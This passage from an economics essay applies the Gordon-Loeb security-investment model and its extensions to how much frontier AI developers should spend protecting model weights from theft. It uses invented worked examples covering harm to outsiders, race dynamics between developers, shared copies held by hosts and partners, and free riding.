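Lelarge also explains why log-convexity is a reasonable assumption for some kinds of security. Suppose a thief has to get past several independent protections, each of which cuts the chance of success by a fixed percentage. A developer would buy the most cost-effective protections first, so each further dollar would cut the thief's remaining chance of success by a smaller percentage than the last. The independent layers in RAND's higher security levels are similar to this. But layers are often less independent than they seem. If one administrator can switch off three of them, a thief who bribes that administrator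 or steals their password can get past all three at once.

### When it pays to spend more than 37%

Lelarge's argument assumes that a developer can buy any amount of protection, but some protections are useless until they are finished. Suppose the developer in the example can improve its security only by building a new data centre for $1.5 billion, which would cut the chance of theft from 20% to 1%. The data centre would prevent $1.9 billion of expected loss, so the developer should build it, even though it costs 75% of the $2 billion expected loss without it. If the data centre cost $2 billion, the developer should spend nothing.

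Gordon and Loeb assume that new security brings no fixed costs, and they note that such costs would raise the share a company should spend. The assumption fits small improvements at a company that already has security staff, but it fits RAND's top security levels much less well, since special hardware and isolated storage probably can't be bought in small increments.

The ceiling can also fail when the first dollars do little good. According to Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Kjell Hausken found the first counterexamples. Hausken tried several alternatives to Gordon and Loeb's formulas, including an S-shaped one in which extra spending becomes more productive at first and less productive later. Protecting weights could follow this pattern, because a developer that closes half of the routes on RAND's list may gain little if thieves switch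 to the others. Closing the last few routes could then do far more good than closing the first few.

Hausken's S-shaped formula breaks the assumption that each dollar does less than the one before. Willemson showed that the ceiling can fail even when all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions hold. The counterexample starts from the formula

*S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*c*)^*k*,

where *c* is the cost of complete protection. Once spending reaches *c*, the chance of theft is zero. The highest share of the expected loss worth spending is ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^(*k* − 1), which approaches 50% as *k* falls towards 2. Gordon and Loeb don't allow the chance to reach zero, so Willemson changes the far end of the curve to keep it slightly above zero, which leaves the best spending as it was. If *k* falls towards 1, the share approaches 100%, but this requires dropping a technical condition on how smooth the curve is.

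The share gets so high because, when *k* is close to 1, the curve is almost a straight line and every dollar prevents nearly the same amount of loss. Suppose that complete protection costs $1.9 billion in the example and each dollar contributes equally. Every dollar then prevents about $1.05 of expected loss, so the developer should spend the full $1.9 billion, or 95% of its expected loss. If complete protection cost $2.1 billion, every dollar would prevent only about 95 cents of expected loss, and the developer should spend nothing. A developer that considers only its average losses should never spend more than the whole expected loss, because security can't save it more than that.

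There is little evidence about which formula best describes real security. In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2010), Willemson discusses a study of Japanese firms by Tanaka and Matsuura, who found that Class II described the spread of email viruses better than Class I. They compared only those two families, so another formula might have done better. A company's experience with email viruses is also weak evidence of how well it would resist a spy agency.

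The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a frontier developer should spend, especially on the largest projects. A much more reliable rule is to stop when the next dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. If protection comes in large steps, though, the developer has to compare the whole cost of each step with the loss it prevents.

### Defences that last for years

The original model covers a single period, as if the developer bought all its security at once and it had no value afterwards. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes it as a static framework and extends it to attacks that come in clusters. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) offers a more useful extension for a developer's yearly budget, because it treats defences as an asset that gradually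 loses value.

In this version, holding a dollar's worth of defences for a year costs the developer δ + *r* dollars. The first part, δ, is the fraction of their value that the defences lose in a year through wear or because attackers find ways around them. The second part, *r*, is the return the developer could have earned by investing the dollar elsewhere. The developer should add defences until another dollar's worth would reduce each year's expected loss by exactly δ + *r* dollars. For Class I with *b* = 1, the best stock of defences is

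(√(*avL* / (*r* + δ)) − 1) / *a*.

Suppose the developer in the example faces the same $10 billion potential loss every year because it keeps releasing new models. If its defences lose 30% of their value each year and it could earn 20% a year by investing its money elsewhere, it should maintain $750 million worth of defences. The chance of theft falls to 5% a year, from 7.1% in the one-period version, and the yearly cost falls from $457 million to $375 million. Of that $375 million, $225 million replaces defences that have worn out or become obsolete. Both the risk and the cost are lower because a dollar spent this year still gives some protection next year.

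Krutilla and colleagues estimate that *r* + δ usually lies between 0.13 and 0.53, though they call these bounds illustrative. Gordon and Loeb's original model corresponds to a value of 1, which would apply, for instance, if defences became worthless after one period. In one set of calculations, the best defences prevented between 59% and 84% of the expected loss, compared with 37% in the original model.

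For log-convex formulas, the yearly cost of the best defences still can't exceed 37% of a year's expected loss. But the value of those defences can reach 0.37/(*r* + δ) times that loss, which is between 70% and 284% of it for the range above. Even a purely self-interested developer may therefore be sensible to spend more than a year's expected loss on a secure data centre.

How far this applies to AI developers depends on how long their defences last. A well-guarded building may be useful for decades, but software defences could age quickly if AI models keep finding new ways into networks. If the defences became worthless within a year, *r* + δ would be at least 1 and the advantage over the one-period version would disappear. Paying a guard this month gives no protection next month. Krutilla and colleagues treat all security spending as buying lasting assets, and they suggest that later work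 should separate those assets from running costs such as wages.

### Losses that could ruin the developer

Both versions assume that the company is risk-neutral, so it considers a 10% chance of losing $10 billion exactly as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion. Gordon and Loeb consider this assumption reasonable for most security decisions but unrealistic for immense losses, and they say their model isn't meant for catastrophic losses or for protecting national assets. A company that especially fears large losses would spend more than the model recommends. Farrow likewise suggests allowing for such fear when a breach threatens intellectual property central to the firm.

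Model weights fit that description well. A developer with little income besides its models might go out of business if its best model were stolen, and might be willing to pay well over $457 million to reduce that risk. This is a good reason to doubt that developers neglect their own interests.

But the people who set the budget may not share the company's interests. Gordon and Loeb note that their model leaves out conflicts between senior managers and the head of information security. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's product launches might refuse a security measure that would delay those launches, even if it would pay for itself over several years.

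## How much more should be spent once harm to others counts?

The developer in the worked example stood to lose $10 billion if its weights were stolen. It spent $457 million on extra security and accepted a 7.1% chance of theft. That budget leaves out harm to everyone else. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou, 2015) presents a version of the Gordon–Loeb model, developed in a project for the US Department of Homeland Security, that includes this harm.

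### The same curve with a bigger loss

The extension keeps the breach probability function and changes only the size of the loss. If someone is certain to attempt a theft, the net benefit to society of spending *z* is

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × (*P* + *E*) − *z*.

Here *E* is the external loss after subtracting whatever other people gain from the theft. Socially optimal spending is the amount at which

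−(∂*S*/∂*z*) × (*P* + *E*) = 1.

The developer's own condition is the same but without *E*. Each dollar prevents less loss than the one before, so a developer that ignores *E* stops at a lower level of spending.

Companies seem to ignore harm to others. Gordon and colleagues interviewed senior executives about security budgets and found that externalities got little if any consideration. Those interviews predate today's AI industry, and some AI developers at least write about harm to others when they set security levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework on how the theft of a model could affect society's ability to govern powerful AI and on how security could hinder innovation, so the company is weighing the two. A developer that gives some weight to *E* will spend more than the self-interested one in the example.

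For the same kinds of formula as before, the 37% ceiling still applies, so socially optimal spending never exceeds 37% of *v*(*P* + *E*), the expected loss to everyone. Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou conclude that counting externalities raises optimal investment by at most 37% of the expected external loss.

Strictly, the ceiling on spending rises by 37% of the expected external loss, and the best amount to spend can rise by a little more. In the worked example, a developer with a private loss of $1.25 billion would spend nothing extra. Adding $550 million of external loss raises the best amount of extra spending to $50 million, which is 45% of the expected external loss of $110 million. But when the external loss is large, the increase is usually far below 37%.

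### The example with $90 billion of external loss

Suppose that a theft would cost other people $90 billion on top of the developer's $10 billion. The figure is invented. The chance of theft without extra spending is still 20%, and security works as well as before (*a* = 4 per billion dollars, *b* = 1). Socially optimal spending is then

(√(4 × 0.2 × 100) − 1) / 4 = $1.99 billion.

| | Developer's choice | Social optimum |
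|---|---|---|
| Extra spending | $0.46 billion | $1.99 billion |
| Chance of theft | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Developer's expected loss | $0.71 billion | $0.22 billion |
| Everyone else's expected loss | $6.36 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Spending plus all expected losses | $7.53 billion | $4.22 billion |

Closing the $1.53 billion gap in security spending would prevent $4.84 billion of expected loss, so the gap costs society a net amount of about $3.3 billion.

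The developer would get only $0.48 billion of that benefit. If it spent the socially optimal amount, its spending and its own expected loss would total $2.21 billion, compared with an expected loss of $2 billion with no extra security. A developer that cared only about its own money would therefore prefer no extra security to the socially optimal amount.

A tenfold loss justifies only about 4.3 times the spending because each additional dollar of security prevents less loss than the one before. At $457 million, the next dollar prevents $1 of the developer's expected loss and $10 of everyone's. The best level of spending for society is the point where that $10 has fallen to $1. With this formula, the benefit of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the square of *az* + 1, so *az* + 1 has to grow by a factor of √10, from 2.83 to 8.94. That means *az*, which is proportional to spending,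 rises from 1.83 to 7.94, or by a factor of about 4.3.

The gap is similar when defences last for several years. In the version of the model by Krutilla and colleagues, the developer maintains $750 million of defences at a yearly cost of $375 million. When the external loss is included, the best stock of defences is $2.91 billion, at a yearly cost of $1.46 billion. The yearly chance of theft falls from 5% to 1.6%, and the shortfall costs society about $2.3 billion a year.

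### Protection that comes in large steps

The formula assumes a developer can buy any amount of security, such as $1.99 billion, but protection against states may not be available in every amount. Suppose that only a $3 billion programme of special buildings, hardware and vetted staff would make much difference, and that it would cut the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. The programme would save the developer $1.5 billion on average, which is less than it costs, so the developer would not buy it. It would save society $15 billion on average. The security gap would then be the full $3 billion, and society's average net loss would be $12 billion.

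*Integrating cost–benefit analysis into the NIST Cybersecurity Framework via the Gordon–Loeb Model* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2020) gives a rule for such choices. The smallest loss that justifies a security step is the step's extra cost divided by the resulting fall in the chance of a breach. The $3 billion programme lowers that chance by 15 percentage points, so the threshold is $3 billion / 0.15, or $20 billion. A developer whose own loss would exceed $20 billion would buy the programme anyway, and if the total loss to everyone were under $20 billion, the programme would not be worth its cost. The developer therefore underinvests only when its own loss is below $20 billion and the total loss is above it.

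They apply the rule to the framework's four tiers of risk management, using invented figures. In one case, a company's information is worth $72.6 million, and its best budget is $4.6 million. The top tier costs $7 million. Moving up to it would cost another $2.4 million and prevent $1.76 million of expected loss, so the company would need at least $0.64 million of other benefits to justify the move, such as business from customers who insist on the top tier. By the same arithmetic, the move would be worthwhile for society if a breach would also cause others about $26 million in losses.

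Gordon, Loeb and Zhou also prove that each higher tier requires a larger loss to justify it, provided that each dollar reduces risk by less than the one before. A company can then consider one tier at a time and stop at the first that isn't worthwhile. This rule could fail badly for model weights. Suppose the first tier costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of theft by a state from 20% to 19.5%, and the second costs another $2 billion and lowers it to 5%. Even a developer that counted the whole $100 billion loss would reject the first tier taken alone, because it reduces the expected loss by only $0.5 billion, and so would never consider the second.

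The highest security levels probably do come in large steps. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo describes RAND's levels as thresholds. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant to protect against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It starts with measures that developers have to plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset, and that some can't be added later.

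RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has since proposed a complete design for purpose-built SL5 sites that run trained models, and concludes that developers could build them now with proven technology. That is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was out of reach, but the design covers only running models. Its fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer that also kept the same weights in an ordinary data centre would gain little from such a site, because a thief could steal them from there instead.

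The case for the $3 billion programme depends on smaller security measures doing little to stop state attackers. If spending $457 million had already cut the chance of theft to 7.1%, cutting it further to 5% would save society only $2.1 billion, less than the programme costs.

The developer may also bear a smaller share of the loss if the thief is a state that doesn't compete for customers. If such a theft cost the developer $2 billion and others $98 billion, the programme would still save society $15 billion but would save the developer only $300 million.

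### Companies that stop at the minimum

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) plans to rate companies' security from three to five stars and publish the ratings so that buyers can take them into account. Kanai and Matsuura adapt the Gordon–Loeb model to these ratings in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*. They assume that even three stars cost more than a company would spend without the scheme. In their model, a company then either spends what it would have spent anyway or spends exactly the minimum for one of the ratings. Beyond that minimum, another dollar of security prevents less than a dollar of loss, so the company spends more only if the next rating is worth the extra cost.

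In Kanai and Matsuura's main simulation, three stars cost 60,000 and four stars cost 75,000, in arbitrary units. Companies moved up to four stars once about two thirds of the market used the scheme. When Kanai and Matsuura cut the cost of three stars to 50,000, companies never moved beyond three. The move to four then cost 25,000, but it brought at most 20,000 in extra business and, by their formulas, about 4,400 in avoided losses. They call this the "checkbox compliance trap".

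A developer at SL3 could face the same problem if customers would pay little more for SL4. The comparison is limited because Kanai and Matsuura chose their figures so that the ratings would compete closely, and the scheme is too new for them to test the model on real companies. They also assume that a better rating deters attackers. They concede that the top rating could instead attract skilled spies by signalling that a company has something valuable, but most spies would already know that about a frontier developer.

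### Preparing before the danger is clear

When security takes years to build, a developer has to start before it knows how dangerous its future models will be. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the SL5 standard, wants developers to be able to meet it within six months of deciding to.

Suppose that spending $1 billion on preparation now would let the developer finish the programme for another $2 billion later, and that without this preparation it would finish too late. If the next model puts $100 billion at risk, finishing the programme brings society a net benefit of $13 billion after subtracting the later $2 billion. Preparing is then worthwhile for society if the chance of such a model is at least one in thirteen, or about 8%. A self-interested developer with $10 billion at stake wouldn't prepare however likely the model was, because it would never pay the later $2 billion to save itself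 $1.5 billion.

High security also has costs outside the security budget. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would keep each protected store of weights in a single facility and require staff to move large amounts of data out of it on encrypted physical media. It warns that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. If the resulting delays cost $5 billion, the programme's full cost is $8 billion, and the loss needed to justify it rises from $20 billion to $53 billion. If they cost $12 billion, the programme would only break even for society in the example.

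Delay is a serious argument against the highest security levels, but it may also widen the gap between what developers spend on security and what would be best for society. Some of what a developer loses through delay goes to its rivals as extra business. The developer counts all of its loss as a cost of security, but society should count only the part that nobody else gains.

### An unknown breach probability function

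In the model, spending lowers the chance of a breach but can't reduce the damage afterwards. This assumption fits weights better than most data, because a developer can't recall stolen weights, whereas a company whose customer records leak can cancel cards and warn people.

The formula is a guess, however. Fitting a formula for weight theft would require data on attempted thefts, some successful, from developers with different security budgets. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed thefts, so researchers have almost no data to fit one to. The next table keeps the $10 billion private loss, the $90 billion external loss and the 20% starting chance of theft, and changes only the assumption about how well security works.

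| Assumption | Developer spends | Social optimum | Cost of the shortfall to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I, *a* = 4 (main example) | $0.46 billion | $1.99 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Class I, *a* = 20 (security works better) | $0.27 billion | $0.95 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Class I, *a* = 0.5 (works worse) | $0 | $4.32 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Class I, *a* = 0.05 (barely works) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
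| Class II, *a* = 1 | $0.73 billion | $2.16 billion | $4.2 billion |
| One $3 billion step, from 20% to 5% | $0 | $3.00 billion | $12.0 billion |

The gap between what a developer spends on security and what it should spend once harm to others counts is largest when security is expensive but still works. A developer will buy a lot of highly effective security out of self-interest, and security that barely works isn't worth buying even to prevent harm to others. If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right about top-priority state operations, the gap for that kind of attack could be zero even though the losses to others would be enormous.

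The choice of formula matters even more for weights that are very easy to steal. Under Class II, optimal spending is zero for a developer with a 90% chance of theft and $10 billion to lose. Including the $90 billion external loss raises it to about $21 billion, which would cut the chance of theft to 9.5%.

All these curves also assume that the developer spends each dollar where it does the most good. Gordon and colleagues point out that companies may choose a poor mix of security measures. A developer that did so could lower its risk without spending more, for example by moving money from office firewalls to protecting the machines that hold the weights. Its spending would then be a poor measure of how much protection it lacked.

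### How the answer varies with the external loss

The $90 billion is even more uncertain than the curve. Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) describes a paper by Gordon, Loeb and Zhou that lists the difficulty of quantifying catastrophic losses among the main obstacles to setting a budget. They propose updating the estimates as new information arrives. That works for frequent small breaches, but a developer may learn very little about the harm from stolen weights until a theft has happened.

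The next table uses the main example's formula again but varies the external loss, net of other people's gains. The private loss stays at $10 billion, so the developer spends $0.46 billion in every case.

| Net external loss | Social optimum | Chance of theft at the optimum | Security gap | Cost of the gap to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$5 billion | $0.25 billion | 10% | −$0.21 billion | $0.06 billion |
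| $0 | $0.46 billion | 7.1% | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $0.75 billion | 5% | $0.29 billion | $0.12 billion |
| $40 billion | $1.33 billion | 3.2% | $0.87 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $90 billion | $1.99 billion | 2.2% | $1.53 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $990 billion | $6.82 billion | 0.7% | $6.36 billion | $57 billion |

In the first row, other people gain more from the theft than they lose, as with the translation model, and the developer spends too much. When the external loss is no bigger than the private loss, the developer spends too little, but the shortfall costs little. It costs much more when outsiders lose several times as much as the developer.

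Socially optimal spending changes much less than the loss does. Suppose that 98% of thefts would do $10 billion of harm to outsiders and 2% would do $4 trillion, perhaps by helping someone start a pandemic. The average is about $90 billion, and nearly all of it comes from the rare catastrophe. Nobody can say with confidence whether the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 2% or 4%. Going from 1% to 4% raises the average external loss from about $50 billion to about $170 billion, but raises socially optimal spending only from $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion.

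Like the original model, these averages assume risk neutrality. People who especially fear a disaster would want to spend more.

A rough estimate can be enough to choose between two budgets. By the rule for steps, society should prefer a budget of $1.99 billion to one of $457 million whenever the net external loss is above about $22 billion. A government that couldn't tell whether the loss was $40 billion or $400 billion would still know to prefer the larger budget. But if free models were about to match the stolen one and the external loss was only $10 billion, spending $1.99 billion would waste about $680 million compared with the best choice, while leaving the decision to the developer would waste only $120 million.

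## How do rivals and attackers change what a developer spends?

The calculations so far leave out the possibility that a rival will release a better model while the developer builds its defences. They are also based on the assumption that thieves will attack the developer however strong those defences are, when in practice thieves can choose among several targets. Rivals usually give a developer a reason to spend less on security, but thieves looking for the easiest target can lead it to spend more.

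### What strong protection costs besides money

Brundage argues that companies resist new security measures mainly because the measures slow research and product launches, and less because of the cost of staff and equipment.

Isolation causes much of the delay. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the network on which a developer builds and trains its models has no connection to the outside world, and the weights sit in even more isolated enclaves inside it. Any program that reads the weights directly must run in an enclave, after staff have tested and approved it. These rules cover much everyday research, such as fine-tuning a model or studying its internal workings. Under RAND's SL5 measures, engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault in a product.

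SL5 also requires software and hardware to come from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable source, but AI companies now combine products, data and code from many places.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about staff access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that about 1,000 employees at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could interact with the weights in their daily work. Shutting out most of them would leave fewer people to spot and solve research problems. Brundage adds that American developers can't require a government security clearance for everyone, because they depend on many researchers who aren't citizens.

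Nearly all research and customer use needs only a model's answers, which an interface can provide without releasing the weights. RAND expects such interfaces to considerably reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

Published estimates of the total cost are rough and cover different things. Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That sum covers entire data centres, so the security alone would cost less. Gekker and colleagues expected SL5 to take at least five years, while in Dean's scenario, governments take a developer from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months, as a top priority and with the help of superhuman AI. The watchdog site AI Lab Watch warns that a developer can't just switch to SL5 when it needs to, because rushing would probably be prohibitively expensive.

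Brundage discusses lost productivity only hypothetically, saying that a company could not accept a measure that slowed its research by 50%, though most measures would slow it far less. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre a year late, whatever the reason, would cost more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime. If the cost is proportional to size, a security requirement that delayed a one-gigawatt site by three months would cost over $1.2 billion. None of these figures measures how much research a developer would lose by working under SL4 or SL5 rules.

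### A race between two developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety and security. If one company speeds up by spending less on precautions, its rivals expect to finish further behind, which gives them a reason to cut their own spending. If they all do this, they end up in roughly the same order but with riskier products. Nevo applies the same argument to security, saying that a company that invests heavily while its rivals don't will fall behind them.

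A game with invented numbers shows how this works. Two equally good developers are about to release new models. Each can adopt a security programme that delays its release by three months and lowers its chance of theft from 20% to 10%. A theft would cost the developer $10 billion, so the programme saves it $1 billion on average. If both release at the same time, each earns $20 billion. If only one delays, it earns $16 billion and its rival earns $24 billion.

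The table gives each developer's earnings minus its expected loss from theft, in billions of dollars, with the first developer's figure first.

| | Second developer protects | Second developer skips |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer protects** | 19, 19 | 15, 22 |
| **First developer skips** | 22, 15 | 18, 18 |

If the second developer adopts the programme to protect its weights, the first gets $22 billion by skipping it and $19 billion by adopting it. If the second skips it, the first gets $18 billion by skipping and $15 billion by adopting. Each developer gets $3 billion more by skipping whatever the other does, so both skip, and each ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had adopted the programme. If a theft would also cost outsiders $90 billion, their expected loss from each developer is $18 billion when it skips the programme, compared with $9 billion when it adopts it.

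In this game, a developer that was certain of its rival's cooperation would still gain by skipping the programme, so trust doesn't help, although Askell and colleagues list it among five factors that make cooperation more likely. The other four factors concern the payoffs, such as how much a company gains by cheating and how much it loses if others cheat. Repeated dealings can change those payoffs, since a developer that skips the programme this year may provoke its rival into skipping the next one. That works only if each company can see what the other has done, which is difficult with security. Customers can tell little from a released model about how well its maker guards the weights. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) question whether self-regulation will be adequate, partly because of competitive pressure.

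The game's outcome depends heavily on the $4 billion cost of being late. If the delay cost $500 million instead, each developer would adopt the programme out of self-interest. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may bring little advantage in AI. Later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes with customers, and some studies find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. The drug industry also shows that a race to market need not ruin safety. Askell and colleagues attribute the difference from AI largely to regulation, liability and market pressure, which make safety failures expensive.

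The $4 billion that a late developer loses is a transfer to its rival. Customers lose something by waiting three months for a better model. The programme prevents $10 billion of expected losses to the developer and outsiders combined, so society gains from it unless the wait costs customers more than that.

### A theft could erase the lead

A developer that skips security to stay ahead may lose its lead to a thief. In its study of research know-how, RAND warns that leaks could wipe out advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. The risk grows as AI does more of the research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research. At that point, a model may be worth more for the discoveries it makes inside the company than for sales to customers. A thief could use the same model to speed up its own research. Dean expected American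 companies to tighten their security at about that stage, because a lead in automated research can compound.

Write *D* for what the delay costs the developer, including the price of the programme, and *V* for everything the developer would lose in a theft, including the value of its lead. If the programme lowers the chance of theft by Δ*p*, the developer should adopt it when

Δ*p* × *V* > *D*.

In the game, Δ*p* is 10% and *D* is $4 billion, so the developer adopts the programme only if *V* is more than $40 billion. With *V* at $10 billion, it doesn't. If a theft would instead cost the developer $50 billion, because the model speeds up its work on every later model, the programme saves $5 billion on average. That is more than the $4 billion that being late still costs, so adopting the programme is the better choice whatever the rival does, and there is no race to the bottom.

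The same test favours measures that cause little delay. At the game's rate, a week's delay costs about $300 million. Even a developer with only $10 billion to lose would accept that delay if it cut the chance of theft by just over three percentage points. Competition therefore mainly discourages slow improvements, such as moving research to an isolated network, and has little effect on quick ones.

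*V* may not usually be large enough to justify the slow measures. A lead of a few months isn't worth much more than a few months' extra profit, unless the lead compounds. In early December 2026, the best free model was about three months behind the best model on public sale. If that lead earned a developer $5 billion a month, a theft on release day could cost the developer about $15 billion, far less than the $40 billion in the example.

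Security measures that slow development can also use up the lead they are meant to protect. A developer that works at half its rival's speed loses half a month of its lead every month, so a three-month lead is gone in six months. With a 10% slowdown, the same lead lasts two and a half years.

How much of the lead's value, *V*, the developer loses also depends on the thief. Quiet spying leaves most of it intact, but the developer could lose nearly all of it if the thief passes the weights to companies that sell to the same customers or build the next model.

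Close rivals change both sides of the test. A short delay can then lose a developer first place, which raises *D*, and a narrow lead leaves less for a thief to take, which lowers *V*. A developer far ahead of its rivals can delay with less risk to its lead, and it has more to protect. Askell and colleagues likewise expect companies to trade away more safety for speed when the front-runners are close together.

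### A market where competition increases investment

Competition can also push companies to spend more on precautions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its AI to answer customers. The AI sometimes gives bad advice, which costs the agencies money through penalties or lost reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. The formula for the cost of accidents has the same form as Gordon and Loeb's Class I.

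The developer invests first, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. The agencies then make their own safety investments and compete for customers.

Tsoy finds that the agencies invest more than would maximise the whole industry's profit. A safer agency has lower costs, so it can win customers from the others, but those customers add nothing to the industry's total. The agencies may even invest more than is best for companies and consumers together, if accidents do no further harm to consumers. With *m* agencies, and with γ measuring from 0 to 1 how interchangeable their services are, this happens when

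γ²(*m* − 1) + γ > 2.

If γ is one half, it takes more than seven agencies. But adding agencies also shrinks each one's profit, so each invests less than it would with fewer competitors.

The developer may invest too little because safer training helps every agency, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. Suppose it charges flat subscriptions, its bargaining power brings it half the benefit, and it needs four times as much safety data to make its training twice as useful. As long as the agencies still do some training themselves, the developer collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit, because half the reward justifies making its training only half as useful.

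These results apply to weight security only by analogy. Tsoy studies small, frequent errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that AI doesn't let one agency drive the others out of business, and the model includes no thieves and no race between developers. In an extension with several developers, they charge lower fees but invest the same amount in safety.

The comparison probably understates the problem for weights. Travel agencies pay more for a model that gives bad advice less often because the advice affects their own business. Theft of the weights may not hurt them at all, and could even help them if it leads to a cheaper copy. Most would then have no reason to pay more for better-guarded weights, so the developer would recover much less than half of the benefit.

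### Copies held by hosts and partners

Many developers run their models in data centres that belong to other companies. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and RAND warns that a less secure copy can undermine an otherwise comprehensive defence. Economists use the term interdependent security for situations where one party's risk depends on how well others defend themselves.

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed such situations in *Interdependent Security* (2003), using airline baggage as their main example. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still load a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline's flight, as happened with Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. Screening is therefore worth less to an airline whose partners don't screen, because its plane may be lost anyway.

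The same reasoning applies to two companies that develop a model together and each keep a copy of the weights. Suppose that a theft of either copy would cost each company $10 billion, that thieves have a 20% chance of stealing each unprotected copy, and that complete protection for one copy costs $1.8 billion. If its partner has protected its copy, a company that protects its own removes the remaining 20% risk and cuts its expected loss by $2 billion. If its partner hasn't, protection lowers the total chance of theft from 36% to 20% and cuts the expected loss by only $1.6 billion. Each company therefore buys protection only if it expects the other to.

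Unlike in the race, the decision here depends on trust. By the test that Askell and colleagues use, a company should buy protection if the expected result of cooperating is better than that of not cooperating. With these figures, that is true whenever it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to buy protection too. Two companies with identical finances could both buy protection or both go without, depending only on what they expect of each other.

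A cloud host would usually lose less from a theft than the developer would. If the host would lose $1 billion, protecting its copy lowers its expected loss by at most $200 million, so it won't spend $1.8 billion to do so. The developer expects this and doesn't protect its own copy either, so the chance of theft stays at 36%.

A contract can solve this problem. Protecting both copies costs $3.6 billion and saves the developer and host a combined $3.96 billion, so the developer can pay the host to improve its security and both can gain. But in agreeing to a contract, the two consider only their own losses. If protection cost $2.5 billion per copy, they would not buy it, even if a theft would do $90 billion of harm to outsiders. In that case, protecting both copies would cost $5 billion and prevent about $36 billion of expected losses across all parties.

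### When one leak is enough

A developer has no contract with most of its rivals, yet a leak at one developer can reduce the value of security at all the others. Attackers who want a frontier model for hacking may not care whose it is.

Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each has an independent 20% chance of a theft. The chance that at least one model leaks is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If one developer spends $1.99 billion, the social optimum in the main example, its own chance of a theft falls to 2.2%, but the chance that at least one model leaks only falls to 60%. If all five spend that much, it falls to 11%. The public benefits more than twice as much from the last developer's improvement as from the first's, because the last lowers the chance of a leak by 16 percentage points and the first by 7.

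If other developers' models remain easy to steal, that is a reason not to expect one developer to spend heavily on protecting its own. The chance that none of the other four models leaks is 41%. If a theft causes a loss only in that case, its expected cost falls from $10 billion to about $4.1 billion for the developer, and from $90 billion to about $36.9 billion for everyone else.

| Security at the other four | Developer spends | Social optimum for this developer |
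|---|---|---|
| No leak possible | $0.46 billion | $1.99 billion |
| Each has a 20% chance of theft | $0.20 billion | $1.18 billion |

Weak security at rival developers makes the developer spend less than half as much. It also lowers the socially optimal level of spending, but that level is still almost $1 billion above what the developer spends. The example exaggerates the effect if the models differ. A leak of the second-best model only slightly reduces the value of protecting a much better one, and a developer may still lose customers to a copy of its own model.

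In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian studied how people share the work of protecting a system. Sometimes security depends on the weakest participant, as when a city wall is only as good as its lowest section. The participant with the least to gain relative to the cost then sets the height of the whole wall, because nobody else benefits from building higher. The public's protection against leaks comes close to this case when several developers have similar models.

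In another of Varian's cases, security depends on everyone's combined effort. The participant with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others free ride, benefiting without contributing. AI developers face this problem with security research. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, current AI chips lack some of the protection SL5 requires, and chip makers take years to add such features. Once a chip has them, every developer can buy it.

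Suppose a suitable design costs $500 million and would save each of five developers $200 million. No developer would pay for it alone, although together they would save $1 billion. If the design would save one of them $600 million, that developer would pay the full cost and the others would contribute nothing.

Developers can avoid some of this waste by working together. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* comes from a group that has brought about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators into a shared project. Brundage proposes that companies work on different parts of the problem and publish their results. Sharing a design doesn't end the race between companies, however, because each one still has to decide whether to accept the delay that using it causes.

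### Attackers who choose the easier target

Stronger defences at one developer can send thieves to another, an effect the earlier examples left out. Suppose a thief has the resources to attack only one of two developers whose models are equally good, and picks the one with weaker defences.

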